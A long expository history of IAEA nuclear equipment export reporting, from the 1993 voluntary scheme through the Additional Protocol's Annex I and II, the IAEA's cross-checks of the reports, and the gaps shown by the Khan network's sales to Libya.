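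In the final version, the Secretariat recommended only the reports on which it saw an "emerging consensus". For equipment, only exporters would report, and their governments already had licence files to draw on. Some importing governments had no adequate system for recording imports, and the Secretariat suggested that exporters could help by telling the IAEA about sales to those countries.

Without import reports, the IAEA could no longer compare the importer's and exporter's accounts of an equipment sale. This mattered little in a case like Iraq's, where the buyer would have reported nothing anyway. But an honest importer's report could have shown that a supplier was failing to report its sales, and now the IAEA would have no routine way to detect this.

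The end of routine verification affected even the exports that suppliers reported. If a supplier reported selling centrifuge parts to a buyer with a declared enrichment plant, the sale would look normal in the records, but an inspector might have found that the parts had never reached the plant.

### Voluntary reports before the scheme

The Board discussed the May papers in June 1992. Many members favoured universal reporting but had reservations about imports and questions about the list and how the system would work. Goodman and Stern say the Board was not ready to endorse a universal obligation. Instead, it told the Secretariat to revise the papers in consultation with governments. In the meantime, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), states willing to provide the information voluntarily would do so "as they deemed appropriate".

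Blix wrote to governments on 7 July inviting them to report, and the Secretariat sent out forms. The twelve members of the European Community replied together on 30 November 1992. Their notes, which the IAEA published as *Communication Received from the Member States of the European Community* (1992), show what a group of willing suppliers would offer.

For equipment, each government would send the IAEA a list, within 60 days of the end of every quarter, of the items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list for which it had approved an export licence, with the country of destination, the consignee and the declared end use. For concentrate and other partly refined material, the European Commission would report imports and exports on the governments' behalf as soon as possible after each transfer, and total civilian production of nuclear-grade material every six months. It would also pass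 on data it already collected about other nuclear material under Euratom rules but did not have to give the IAEA. The reports would cover the period from 1 January 1993.

The offer was generous on production, which the Secretariat had already dropped from its May papers, but limited on equipment. It covered licences rather than shipments, and the notes did not mention quantities. It left out sales between Community countries, and governments could withhold other details under national law or confidentiality rules. Each government also said it would inform the buyer's government of the licences it had issued. A government planning to hide a purchase would therefore know that the IAEA had heard about it, which might deter the government but would also give it time to prepare an explanation.

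The twelve governments asked Blix to confirm three conditions: the IAEA would not treat the information as part of their safeguards agreements, would not routinely verify it, and would keep it as confidential as information it received under those agreements. The governments could then send more data without giving inspectors new rights.

In Britain, Tim Eggar, a minister in the trade ministry, told parliament in a written answer on 24 June 1993 that his department would send the data on licensed equipment each quarter, while the Commission was providing the information on nuclear material (Hansard, 1993). Finland, which joined the European Union in 1995, sent the IAEA its own note in February 1996, which the IAEA published as an addendum to the Community's offer.

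### The disputes over "universal" and the list

The Board took up GOV/2629 in February 1993, after further consultations and a briefing for member states in December. Blix told the Board that most major supplier states were willing to provide significant parts of the information. The great majority of governments accepted his recommendations. Sweden wanted a one-year trial, and Egypt suggested two years.

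The Secretariat had called its plan a "universal reporting system". China, Mexico and Algeria objected that this name misrepresented a system that states were free to ignore, and preferred "voluntary reporting mechanism". The Secretariat agreed that the measure was voluntary, but said it ultimately wanted every state to participate. The name mattered because a government that accepted a "universal system" might later find others treating its participation as a duty. The chairman used "reporting scheme" in his summing up. The Board recorded that participation would be voluntary and that it hoped all states would join.

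Some governments kept using the old name. At the General Conference later that year, one speaker said the Board had decided to set up a "universal reporting system", according to the IAEA's record. Another said the system covered "both importers and exporters of nuclear material and equipment", although the Board had asked only exporters for regular reports on equipment.

The argument over the list took longer to resolve. In GOV/2629 the Secretariat had expected states to use the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list "as amended from time to time". This would have let the group's members change what other states reported to the IAEA, and the developing countries had no say in the group. The Group of 77 wanted the Board to make clear that using the list did not mean approving of the Nuclear Suppliers Group or its work. It also wanted assurances that the scheme was voluntary, included no verification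 and would not harm industrial development in developing countries. It said that changes to the list should apply only after the Board had approved them.

The United States wanted changes to the list to take effect automatically unless a participating government objected within six months. The chairman first proposed a version of this in which a state that rejected a change could keep reporting from the list it accepted. That would have kept the scheme up to date, but two suppliers could have reported different goods. The Group of 77 still wanted the Board to decide on changes.

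After more negotiation, the Board encouraged states to use the list as it stood "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only". Suppliers could therefore report from a list that their export officials already used, as the European Community had offered to do three months earlier. Any change to the list for the scheme's purposes would need the Board's approval, which gave importing states a say in its contents. However, the reports could fall behind the suppliers' own controls, and the Board has updated the scheme's list only twice.

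The list did not include dual-use goods, so the scheme left out part of what Iraq had bought.

### What the scheme asked for

The Board's final decision was slightly broader than the reports that the Secretariat had recommended. As the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1993) describes it, the Board encouraged all member states to report:

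- exports of nuclear material;
- imports of nuclear material;
- exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material.

It also invited willing states to report their production of nuclear material and their imports of equipment and non-nuclear material. Both kinds of report therefore remained in the voluntary scheme, but only as optional additions.

A participating exporter would therefore tell the IAEA about the sale of the pressure vessel, but the buyer would not have to report it. The IAEA could then check whether the buyer had declared a reactor that the vessel might fit and, if not, ask for an explanation. The scheme did not give inspectors a right to search for the vessel. They would have to rely on the safeguards agreement for that, including the power to request a special inspection. The Board had said in February 1992 that it expected the agency to use this power only rarely.

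If the exporter had not joined the scheme, the IAEA would be no better informed than before.

### Few reports

The first response to voluntary reporting was encouraging. According to the IAEA's 1993 report, 26 member states and the European Commission offered all or part of the information in response to the 1992 invitation, in some cases with conditions. Twelve of the 26 were the European Community states.

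By September 1993 only eight states had sent any reports, whether under the 1992 invitation or the scheme that followed. Three had reported export licences for equipment or non-nuclear material, and one had reported actual imports of such goods. Three had reported exports of nuclear material, three had reported their stocks and one had reported its production. These counts total eleven, so some states must have sent more than one kind of report.

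The formal scheme had drawn even less interest. Only three states had answered the Secretariat's letters about it, and two of those had already replied to the 1992 invitation. The Secretariat expected more of the original 26 to join. It also planned to contact the states already reporting, to make sure they provided the information "in a useful manner".

Seven months was a short time to judge the scheme, and some of the delay was administrative. The European Commission, for example, first had to amend a Euratom regulation, and the amendment took effect only in August 1993. But Blix was still disappointed with participation in 1997. In a speech to a seminar on export controls that year, he promoted the scheme but said that it "has limitations – it is voluntary and not all States participate". He hoped that the Additional Protocol would make such reporting binding.

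Participation grew little after that. According to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2022, cited by Goodman and Stern, 35 states and the European Union had committed to the scheme, but few states had submitted reports. If the 26 offers of 1992 are a fair starting point, the scheme gained about nine states in thirty years.

Goodman and Stern conclude that the Secretariat and the participating states evidently think compulsory reports under the Additional Protocol have superseded the scheme. That is a reasonable explanation for the low numbers in 2022, since a state that must report an export under the protocol gains little by reporting it again voluntarily. It cannot explain the slow start in 1993, before the protocol existed. The number of states is also an imperfect measure of how much the IAEA learned, because reports from a few large exporters could have covered more of the trade in nuclear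 equipment than reports from dozens of states that exported none.

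## Mandatory equipment reports under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol made equipment reports, which few governments had sent voluntarily, a legal duty. A state with a protocol in force must tell the IAEA every quarter which listed items it has exported, how many, when they left and where the buyer will use them. The committee that negotiated the protocol adopted the voluntary scheme's equipment list with hardly any debate, but argued for months over a separate list of manufacturing activities. By the end of 2023, more than 140 states had protocols in force, but several states with sizeable nuclear programmes did not, and most of the nuclear-weapon states had accepted only part of the model text.

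### Committee 24

In late 1993, the Secretariat began a wider reform of safeguards called Programme 93+2. The programme separated measures that existing agreements allowed from those, such as reports on equipment, that needed new legal authority.

In May 1996 the Secretariat gave the Board a draft protocol. On 14 June the Board set up a committee, usually called Committee 24, to negotiate the text. Any member state could take part, and, according to the IAEA, 61 states attended the first meetings in early July. The committee finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May.

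The Secretariat told the committee that it wanted to make the voluntary reports a legal obligation, while allowing for the trouble some states had in compiling them. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, its first drafts covered more than the voluntary scheme. States would have reported export licences, actual exports and imports where they had the information, and trade in dual-use goods that the Board would specify. The Secretariat had dropped the separate dual-use category by its third draft.

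Import reports caused the most disagreement. Egypt, Germany, Spain and Switzerland wanted to delete them, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and six other states wanted to keep them. Austria thought importers should also say how and where they would use each item. By January 1997 many governments, including Germany and the United States, supported a compromise under which the importing state would only have to confirm what the exporting state had reported, and only when the IAEA asked. The European Community had suggested something similar in 1992. Australia, Austria and the Czech Republic still wanted importers to provide the information without waiting for a request, but the compromise prevailed. It spared governments without a good system for recording imports from having to report them routinely, and it gave the IAEA a way to obtain the buyer's account of a sale, which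 the 1993 scheme had left optional.

The committee also had to choose whether governments would report licences or shipments. China argued that shipments mattered more, because a company may receive a licence and never export anything. Several governments wanted both reported. The Secretariat would have liked information on licences granted, licences refused and actual trade, but it considered actual exports more useful than licences. The final text requires only exports to be reported. The IAEA therefore receives firmer information than it would have from the lists of licences that the European Community offered in 1992. But the article gives it no right to learn of refused licences, which might show what a government had tried to buy.

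### A list that nobody wanted to reopen

The committee used the list of goods that the Board had approved for the voluntary scheme. The list came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it became Annex II. In January 1997 Germany asked the committee to accept it without detailed discussion. Austria said the only necessary change was to remove the word "voluntary" from the title.

*The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) quotes two of the speakers. Richard Hooper, a senior member of the Secretariat, "could not imagine any list that had been discussed at greater length". Reinhard Loosch, the German delegate, was sure that the Board would not want anyone to spend years going over it again. Nobody commented on the list at the April meetings, and the chairman concluded that the committee was satisfied with it.

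The lack of debate is notable because the same list had divided the Board four years earlier, when it was presented as the work of a suppliers' group. By 1997 the Board controlled any changes to it. The silence shows that no government considered the contents worth another negotiation, but not that every government thought they were right.

Historians disagree about which edition of the suppliers' list the committee adopted as Annex II. Rosenthal and colleagues say that Annex II is identical to the October 1995 edition, while Goodman and Stern trace it to the April 1994 edition. The difference is probably small. The Board updated the scheme's list in December 1994 to match a change by the suppliers, and again in March 1996 to match their new specification for graphite. Annex II therefore appears to combine the 1994 text with the later graphite entry.

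### The argument over manufacturing

Annex I, which had no such history, lists activities, mostly the manufacture of nuclear equipment, that a state must report even if nothing crosses a border. The Secretariat wanted to know whether a country was making more centrifuges or control rods than its declared nuclear programme could use. In its draft, the Secretariat named sixteen kinds of item and asked for the location, current annual production and approximate capacity of each plant that made, assembled or maintained them.

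Companies regarded their production figures as commercially sensitive, and Belgium and Brazil objected to disclosing them. The United States replied that a large gap between a plant's capacity and its declared production might point to undeclared activity. Germany thought order-of-magnitude figures would be enough to detect such a gap. The committee settled on a description of "the scale of operations" at each location but did not define the phrase.

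Governments also disagreed about whether to include maintenance. The Secretariat pointed out that a state might use sensitive equipment without making any, but would certainly have to maintain it. When technicians clean an electromagnetic separator, for example, they recover a significant amount of enriched uranium. Several governments still wanted maintenance removed, and the committee agreed, reasoning that a state would rarely, if ever, do maintenance alone and only at places it had not otherwise reported.

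The longest argument was about beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, three materials on the draft list that have civilian as well as military uses. Canada left them out of a compromise list in January 1997. Australia, Algeria and New Zealand wanted to put facilities that recover tritium back on the list. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that raises the yield of fission bombs, and they argued that a reasonably competent state could build a tritium-boosted bomb as its first weapon. Japan had earlier argued that tritium was needed only for hydrogen bombs, which no state could build without first having an atomic bomb. It concluded that if safeguards prevented the atomic bomb, nobody needed to report tritium.

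The Secretariat first supported including all three materials, then accepted their omission. The chairman said that including them did not have enough support, but he strongly encouraged states to give the IAEA information about them. Reporting on them therefore remained voluntary. The final Annex I lists fifteen activities, including some that the committee added to the Secretariat's draft, such as making machines that chop up spent fuel.

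### How the lists can change

Changing a list that is part of a treaty normally requires every party's consent. Most governments in the committee wanted a quicker method, but several did not want to be bound by changes made by a Board on which they might not have a seat. Spain, Mexico, Brazil and Turkey therefore wanted the General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit, to approve changes as well. Egypt and Syria wanted each state to approve any change that would apply to it. Germany warned that this would be slow and would leave states reporting from different lists.

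Under a compromise that Belgium proposed, the Board may amend either annex after hearing from a working group of experts that any member state can join. An amendment takes effect four months later for every state with a protocol, whether or not that state agreed. Governments that had insisted in 1993 on controlling the list through the Board thus accepted that the Board could add to their legal duties, though as of 2023 it had never done so.

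### What Article 2.a.(ix) requires

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) sets out the reporting duty in Article 2.a.(ix). For each export of an Annex II item, the state gives:

- the identity of the item;
- the quantity;
- the location where the receiving state intends to use it;
- the date of export, or the expected date where appropriate.

The location is an important addition because governments' evidence about Iraq's centrifuge imports had not identified a site that inspectors could ask to visit. The exporter usually has to rely on the buyer to provide the location.

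Article 3 sets the deadlines:

| Information | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Exports of Annex II items | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Confirmation of an Annex II import | Within 60 days of the IAEA's request |
| Annex I activities, first declaration | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force |
| Annex I activities, later updates | By 15 May each year, for the previous calendar year |

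The export deadline is the same one the European Community set itself in its voluntary offer of 1992. Under this schedule, the IAEA may not learn of equipment shipped on the first day of a quarter until about five months later. By contrast, the French and Chinese letters on nuclear material promised notice ten days before an export. Quarterly reports can help the IAEA find an unexplained purchase, but they normally arrive too late for anyone to examine the goods on delivery.

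The rule on imports contained a drafting error when the IAEA first printed the protocol in September 1997. It required the importing state to confirm information provided under the paragraph on exports, which covers that state's own exports. The corrected text refers to information from "another State" about an export to the importing state. It does not appear to require the other state to have reported under its own protocol, so an importer with a protocol may have to confirm a sale that the exporter reported voluntarily.

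Exporters have no duty to tell the buyer's government what they have reported. Rosenthal and colleagues note that doing so would make confirmation easier. It would also warn a dishonest buyer.

The protocol separately extends reporting on partly refined uranium and thorium. States must now report large exports and imports of this material for non-nuclear purposes, which the older agreements exempted. The annual thresholds are ten tonnes for uranium, as in the British protocol, and twenty tonnes for thorium.

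### The seven categories of Annex II

Annex II fills 42 pages, much of them technical description. It has seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Reactors and their equipment | Zirconium tubes made for reactors, above 500 kg in twelve months |
| Non-nuclear materials for reactors | Heavy water, above 200 kg of deuterium to one country in twelve months |
| Reprocessing plants | Remotely operated machines that chop up spent fuel |
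| Fuel fabrication plants | Equipment that seals nuclear material inside its metal cladding |
| Plants that separate uranium isotopes | Rotor tubes for gas centrifuges |
| Plants that produce heavy water | Towers in which deuterium passes between water and hydrogen sulphide gas |
| Plants that convert uranium | Systems that turn uranium tetrafluoride into hexafluoride |

The seventh and last category was included because the committee used the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Goodman and Stern explain that the Zangger Committee's list covered equipment for special fissionable material, while the suppliers' list also covered equipment for producing and processing source material, such as natural uranium. The seventh category would have covered some of the unreported equipment for Iraq's conversion plant at Al Jesira.

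Some entries are precise enough for an official to check by measurement. For example, a diameter of no more than 175 millimetres is one feature that may identify a cylindrical storage vessel for reprocessing. Other entries need more judgement. The fuel fabrication category describes what the equipment does but does not list individual machines. For very pure graphite, the exporting government decides whether the buyer will use it in a reactor, and need not report the sale if it decides the buyer will not.

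Where the list sets a minimum quantity, the minimum applies to total exports to one country over twelve months. An exporter cannot avoid a report on heavy water by dividing 300 kilograms of deuterium into three shipments within that period. Most equipment has no minimum, so even a single rotor tube must be reported.

### From a company's form to the quarterly declaration

The IAEA receives these reports from governments, but the goods usually belong to companies. Rosenthal and colleagues observe that the negotiations over equipment were complicated partly because they concerned private business that governments did not generally regulate as nuclear activity. A government that accepts the protocol must therefore find a way to make companies report. In a guide for national officials, the IAEA (2016) expects national procedures to vary with the size of each country's nuclear programme and its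 regulatory system.

The United States signed its protocol in 1998, passed implementing legislation in 2006 and brought the protocol into force in January 2009. It collects reports on Annex II exports through the licensing system that already controlled those exports.

Suppose an American company sells 500 centrifuge rotor tubes to an enrichment plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. A rotor tube is a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum, and its wall moves at about 300 metres a second or more. A tube 15 centimetres across must turn about 38,000 times a minute to reach that speed. Few materials are strong and light enough, and the maker must work to very fine tolerances, so the tubes are hard to mistake for ordinary pipe.

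The company first needs an export licence from the NRC. Its application names the buyer and the end use, so the company and the government already have much of the information the later report will require. The licence does not lead to a report to the IAEA.

The company then ships 300 tubes on 10 February and the other 200 on 5 April. Under the NRC's export rules, it must report each quarter's shipments of Annex II items on Form AP-13 by the 15th of the month after the quarter ends. It sends the form to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, even though the NRC issued the licence. The first shipment must be reported by 15 April and the second by 15 July.

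The government combines these forms with those of other exporters in its quarterly declaration to the IAEA. The declaration for the first quarter is due by 30 May, 60 days after the end of March. By then the 300 tubes may have been at the buyer's plant for more than three months. The other 200 appear in the next declaration, due by 29 August.

The IAEA can now ask the importing government to confirm what the United States reported, if that government also has a protocol in force. If the IAEA asks on 10 June, the answer is due by 9 August. The importing government has to get the information from the enrichment plant or from its own import records.

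The American company must also report on its factory, because making rotor tubes is an Annex I activity. The annual declaration describes the scale of that work. The IAEA therefore learns roughly how much the factory makes and how many tubes it exports, but has no exact production figure from which to subtract the exports.

### Which states the duty binds

A state's reporting duty begins when its own protocol with the IAEA enters into force. The Board's approval of the model text did not oblige any state to conclude one. A state may also apply its protocol provisionally before it enters into force, as Iran did from January 2016 until February 2021.

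If both governments accept the model text in full, the result for a sale of Annex II equipment depends on which of them have protocols in force:

| Exporting state | Importing state | Duty to inform the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Protocol | The exporter reports, and the importer confirms if asked |
| Protocol | No protocol | The exporter reports, but the importer need not confirm |
| No protocol | Protocol | The exporter need not report, and the importer has something to confirm only if another state volunteers the information |
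| No protocol | No protocol | Neither state has a duty under Article 2.a.(ix) |

A supplier with a protocol can therefore give the IAEA information about a buyer that has refused one. The IAEA gets much less information when only the buyer has a protocol, because a buyer need not report a purchase on its own initiative, even if it has accepted every measure.

Rosenthal and colleagues report that 90 parties to the NPT had protocols in force in March 2009. Another 36 had signed one or obtained the Board's approval but had not completed the process. Only six non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Outside the treaty, Israel and Pakistan had taken no steps toward one.

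Mexico brought a protocol into force in 2011. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2023, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed by then. Argentina is a supplier as well as a possible buyer, and it built a research reactor for Egypt in the 1990s. If it sold Egypt another before either country had a protocol in force, neither government would have to report the equipment under Article 2.a.(ix). Egypt would still have to declare the new reactor under its comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the missing reports would matter most if a buyer were trying to hide a plant.

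### The nuclear-weapon states and India

The Board asked states with comprehensive safeguards agreements to accept every measure in the model. It let each of the five nuclear-weapon states choose the measures it thought would help non-proliferation or make safeguards more efficient. Rosenthal and colleagues think the model could not have been approved unless these five states had been willing to accept some of its measures.

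All five nuclear-weapon states had protocols in force by 2009, but the terms differ. The United States accepted all the measures in the model, with an exception for activities of direct national security significance. China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. Export reports fit within that limit because the IAEA can use them to learn what a non-nuclear-weapon state is acquiring. China's protocol, for example, covers exports of Annex II equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states but not to the other nuclear-weapon states. The 1974 letters applied the same limit to exports of nuclear material.

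For states outside both groups, the Board asked only for the measures they were prepared to accept. India, which in 1992 had resisted having new safeguards measures extended to it, concluded a protocol on this basis that entered into force in July 2014. India must report its exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material, and certain exports of nuclear material. The protocol does not require it to report the manufacturing activities in Annex I, and does not give inspectors the wider access that the model provides.

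As a result, India has a legal duty to report its exports of nuclear equipment, although it has never joined the NPT and keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards. Argentina and Brazil have accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, but they have no such duty because neither has an Additional Protocol.

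## How the IAEA uses equipment reports, and what they miss

The IAEA compares equipment reports with one another, with what states declare about their own industries, and with commercial trade data. When the records disagree, the agency can write to the government concerned and, if that government has an Additional Protocol in force, ask to visit the place in question. Officials who know the system say these comparisons have turned up evidence contradicting what states told the agency, but the IAEA's confidentiality rules keep the cases secret. The best-documented illicit trade in centrifuge equipment, the network run by A. Q. Khan, mostly fell outside the reporting duty. The list of reportable goods has not changed since 1997, although the suppliers have updated their own lists.

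### Comparing the records

IAEA analysts cross-check states' declarations of exported equipment much as they match transfers of nuclear material. They start with less information, though, because the importer reports nothing until the IAEA asks it to confirm a sale. For most transfers, they therefore first compare the exporter's report with what the agency already knows about the two countries.

*States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)* describes the questions that analysts ask. Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues from the IAEA, the European Commission and an American laboratory prepared these slides for a 2014 IAEA symposium. For an exporting state, analysts compare its Annex II exports with the manufacturing it declares under Annex I. If the state makes more of an item than its own nuclear programme needs, the surplus should appear among its exports. For a receiving state, they ask whether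 the imports suit its declared plants, and whether it has declared a source, foreign or domestic, for the equipment those plants need. They also look for known nuclear trade agreements that have produced no reported exports.

The slides include an invented example. State A is expanding a centrifuge enrichment plant. It declares that last year it made about 10,000 rotor tubes and assembled about 3,000 centrifuges, and that it exported 1,000 tubes to State B. If each centrifuge contains one tube, the sum is

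10,000 − 3,000 − 1,000 = 6,000 tubes left over

Six thousand spare tubes could supply a secret plant. But some centrifuges have rotors made of several tubes joined end to end, and if each machine has three, the 3,000 centrifuges would have used all 9,000. The factory may also have scrapped faulty tubes or stored some for the expansion. The analyst cannot tell from the declarations alone which explanation is right, and the Annex I figure is only a rough "scale of operations", so such a check usually leads to a further question rather than a finding.

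For State B, analysts would instead want to know whether it has a declared enrichment plant, whether that plant is installing centrifuges at a rate consistent with 1,000 tubes, and whether State B assembles centrifuges itself or has resold the tubes.

Trade data from outside the safeguards system provide another check. They include official statistics, which total the trade in one type of commodity between two countries, and records of individual transactions. The IAEA also has records of goods bought through its own technical assistance projects, and information about attempts to buy nuclear equipment. Goodman and Stern give the example of an export that appears in open trade data but not in the exporting state's declaration, which the IAEA would treat as an inconsistency to resolve. This check works best when traders describe their goods honestly. If a dealer calls a centrifuge casing an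 oilfield part on the customs form, the trade data will list it among thousands of real oilfield parts.

### From a letter to a visit

If trade data show that a state with a protocol in force exported reactor control rods without declaring them, the IAEA official responsible for that country can first write to ask for what the protocol calls "amplifications or clarifications" of its declaration. According to Goodman and Stern, if the answer does not settle the matter, the IAEA can send a more formal letter asking the government to help resolve a specific question or inconsistency. The omission may be a simple mistake. An official may have filed the export under the wrong quarter, or the exporting company may not have known that the item was on the list.

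The next step is complementary access, the protocol's term for visits beyond the agreed points in declared plants where inspectors routinely go. The IAEA is not allowed to use it to check every declaration systematically. If it has a question about what a state reported on equipment, it can request access to a factory that does Annex I work, or to the place where a government has confirmed that an imported item is in use. It must usually let the government explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons.

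At such a place, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records, and take environmental samples, which are swabs of dust that may hold traces of uranium or plutonium. A government that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. If the government denies that the goods arrived, the IAEA has no confirmed location to visit. It may then choose a place itself and ask to take samples there, and to look around if the samples do not answer the question. But it is hard to know where to go, because unused centrifuge parts carry no uranium dust and a government can move them.

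In January 1992, the Secretariat proposed routine checks on imported equipment. Complementary access is much narrower, because the IAEA can visit only after someone has noticed a discrepancy.

### Why the results are hard to judge

Goodman and Stern call the cross-checks a basic method that has been useful for finding anomalies and starting investigations. They write that analysts also use export declarations and other trade data to build timelines, which have occasionally established when a state began or ended an activity and have sometimes contradicted what the IAEA had heard from other sources. They do not name a state, a date or an outcome.

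The omission is unsurprising, because the IAEA keeps declarations and its letters about them confidential. A case normally becomes public only if the Secretariat takes it to the Board and someone releases the paper. A discrepancy that a government clears up in two months leaves no public trace. Goodman worked for the State Department, and two of the people who wrote the slides worked for the IAEA, so they may well have seen cases they could not describe. But no outsider can say how many investigations began with an equipment report, how many of those found anything, or how often a state failed to report and nobody noticed.

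In the published cases, undeclared nuclear work appears to have come to light through parts of the protocol other than export reporting. In August 2004, for instance, six months after its protocol entered into force, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government institute had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The Board expressed serious concern that November but did not find South Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. The disclosure came from preparing the country's first declarations under the protocol. Public accounts do not connect it with any supplier's export report.

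### A buyer without a protocol

Equipment reports probably help the IAEA most in countries it knows least about. According to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), 46 countries had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. For these countries, the IAEA concluded only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion about whether they had undeclared material or plants.

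State B in the example could be one of these countries. It has declared only a research reactor. State A's quarterly declaration then lists 1,000 rotor tubes for an address in State B. A research reactor has no use for rotor tubes, and State B had no duty to tell the IAEA about the purchase or about any factory that assembles centrifuges. State A's report is therefore the only official document that would lead the agency to ask State B about the tubes.

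The IAEA can act on this information only in limited ways. It has no right of complementary access in State B. It can ask State B for an explanation under the safeguards agreement, remind the state that it must supply design information about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, and watch the address by satellite. To do more, the Director General would have to request a special inspection, and the Board expected such inspections to be rare.

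The same information helps with two other groups of states. The first group has small quantities protocols, which suspend most safeguards procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material, and sends the IAEA few reports of its own. The second group has just brought an Additional Protocol into force. When one of these states makes its first declaration, analysts can compare it with the exports that other countries have reported sending there over the years. Those reports can cover years when the state refused a protocol, and the state cannot remove them.

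All this assumes that the seller reports. A buyer that wants to stay hidden will try to find one that does not.

### The Khan network as a test

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a group of dealers and workshop owners in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Their deliveries to Iran began before the voluntary scheme of 1993 and were largely over when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Libya is a fairer test of reporting because it placed its orders between 1997 and 2003. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol and no declared enrichment plant.

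In October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where the authorities removed containers of centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian engineering company. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that the manufacturer had sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The manufacturer said it had not known the parts were for centrifuges. Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors could then examine what it had bought.

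The table takes the main goods in turn and asks whether an Annex II report could have shown them to the IAEA.

| Goods for Libya | Came from | On Annex II? | Duty to report at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete centrifuges | Pakistan | Yes | No, Pakistan has no protocol |
| Casings and other centrifuge parts | Malaysia | Yes, as parts made for centrifuges | No, Malaysia signed a protocol only in 2005 |
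| The same parts, sent on to Libya | Dubai, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No, the country's protocol entered into force in 2010 |
| Centrifuge motors and power supplies | Turkey | Yes, if made for centrifuges | Yes, from July 2001 |
| Machine tools for a Libyan workshop | Europe and elsewhere | No, dual-use | No |
| Pipework to feed uranium gas into centrifuges | South Africa | Yes | None arose, because police seized it in 2004 before export |
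| Centrifuge designs and training | Several countries | No | No |

Only the Turkish goods were both covered by Annex II and exported from a state whose Additional Protocol was in force. Even so, the dealers had a strong incentive to describe these goods to officials as ordinary electrical equipment. Accounts of the network's discovery credit intelligence agencies, which had watched it for years, and do not mention an export report.

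Wider membership might have helped, but it would not have solved the problem. If Malaysia had had a protocol in force, and if the company had recognised and reported what it was making, the consignment of December 2002 would have appeared in a declaration due by 1 March 2003. The IAEA would have learned seven months before the seizure that somebody in Dubai, in a country with no enrichment plant, was buying centrifuge casings, which would have been a strong lead. But the consignment of August 2003, the one on the *BBC China*, would not have been due for declaration until 29 November, almost two months after the ship reached Taranto.

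The second condition is much harder to meet than the first. Malaysia had no general law on exports of sensitive goods until 2010, so its officials would have had no licence file to consult. Whether an item belongs on Annex II usually depends on whether it was "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and a manufacturer who believes a false story about oil and gas will not recognise the item as nuclear. If he does report it, he will list the location of intended use as the address the customer gave him, which in this case was a trading company's.

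The machine tools also matter because a country that buys a flow-forming machine can make its own rotor tubes without importing anything that a supplier must report. The machine presses metal over a rotating form to make a thin-walled tube, and it has many ordinary uses. It is on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list but not on Annex II. Annex I requires a country with a protocol to declare that it makes rotor tubes, but a government with a secret plant would be unlikely to do so. Annex I also doesn't cover centrifuge casings, or pipework of the kind that police found in South Africa.

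Equipment already inside a country is another gap. In 2006 the Secretariat pointed out that it had no routine way to learn what became of sensitive equipment that a state had made itself or removed from a closed plant. It suggested adding the storage of Annex II items to Annex I, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a 2019 study by Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues for the Swedish nuclear regulator.

Governments that mean to comply also leave things out. States sometimes fail to declare parts of a larger plant because they do not think parts count, according to *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), a summary of a panel discussion among safeguards specialists. They may also omit a component that goes to a pilot project or to a laboratory, which is where a secret programme would probably begin.

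The IAEA has tried to reach some of this trade by other means. Its Procurement Outreach Programme invites governments and companies to tell it about suspicious enquiries from buyers. A company that refuses an odd order for high-strength aluminium has no export to report under Annex II, but its information may be more useful than a declaration about a sale to a well-known power station. Refused export licences also involve no export. Rockwood and colleagues suggest that states report these refusals voluntarily, because requiring it would mean amending the protocol's text and then renegotiating every protocol in force.

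### A list from the 1990s

Annex II copies the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list and describes the nuclear equipment of the mid-1990s. The group had revised its list more than a dozen times by 2019. One review, between 2010 and 2013, produced 50 changes to the trigger list and 40 to the dual-use list, according to Sevini, Chatelus and colleagues.

| Subject | Annex II | Suppliers' trigger list |
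|---|---|---|
| Zirconium tubes for reactor fuel | Above 500 kg in twelve months | Above 10 kg |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | Above 30 tonnes to one country in twelve months | Above 1 kg |
| Reactors designed to make no more than 100 g of plutonium a year | Exempt | Included by 2013 |
| Heat exchangers and neutron detectors for reactors | Not listed | Added in 1997 |
| Systems that turn uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride | Not listed | Added in 2000 |
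| Special valves for enrichment plants | Not listed by name | Added in 2007 |
| Designs and other technology | Not covered | Covered |

It is odd that the entry on uranium tetrachloride is missing, because electromagnetic separation, one of Iraq's enrichment methods, requires that compound. A state with an Additional Protocol must report exports of separators but not of the equipment that makes the uranium tetrachloride they process.

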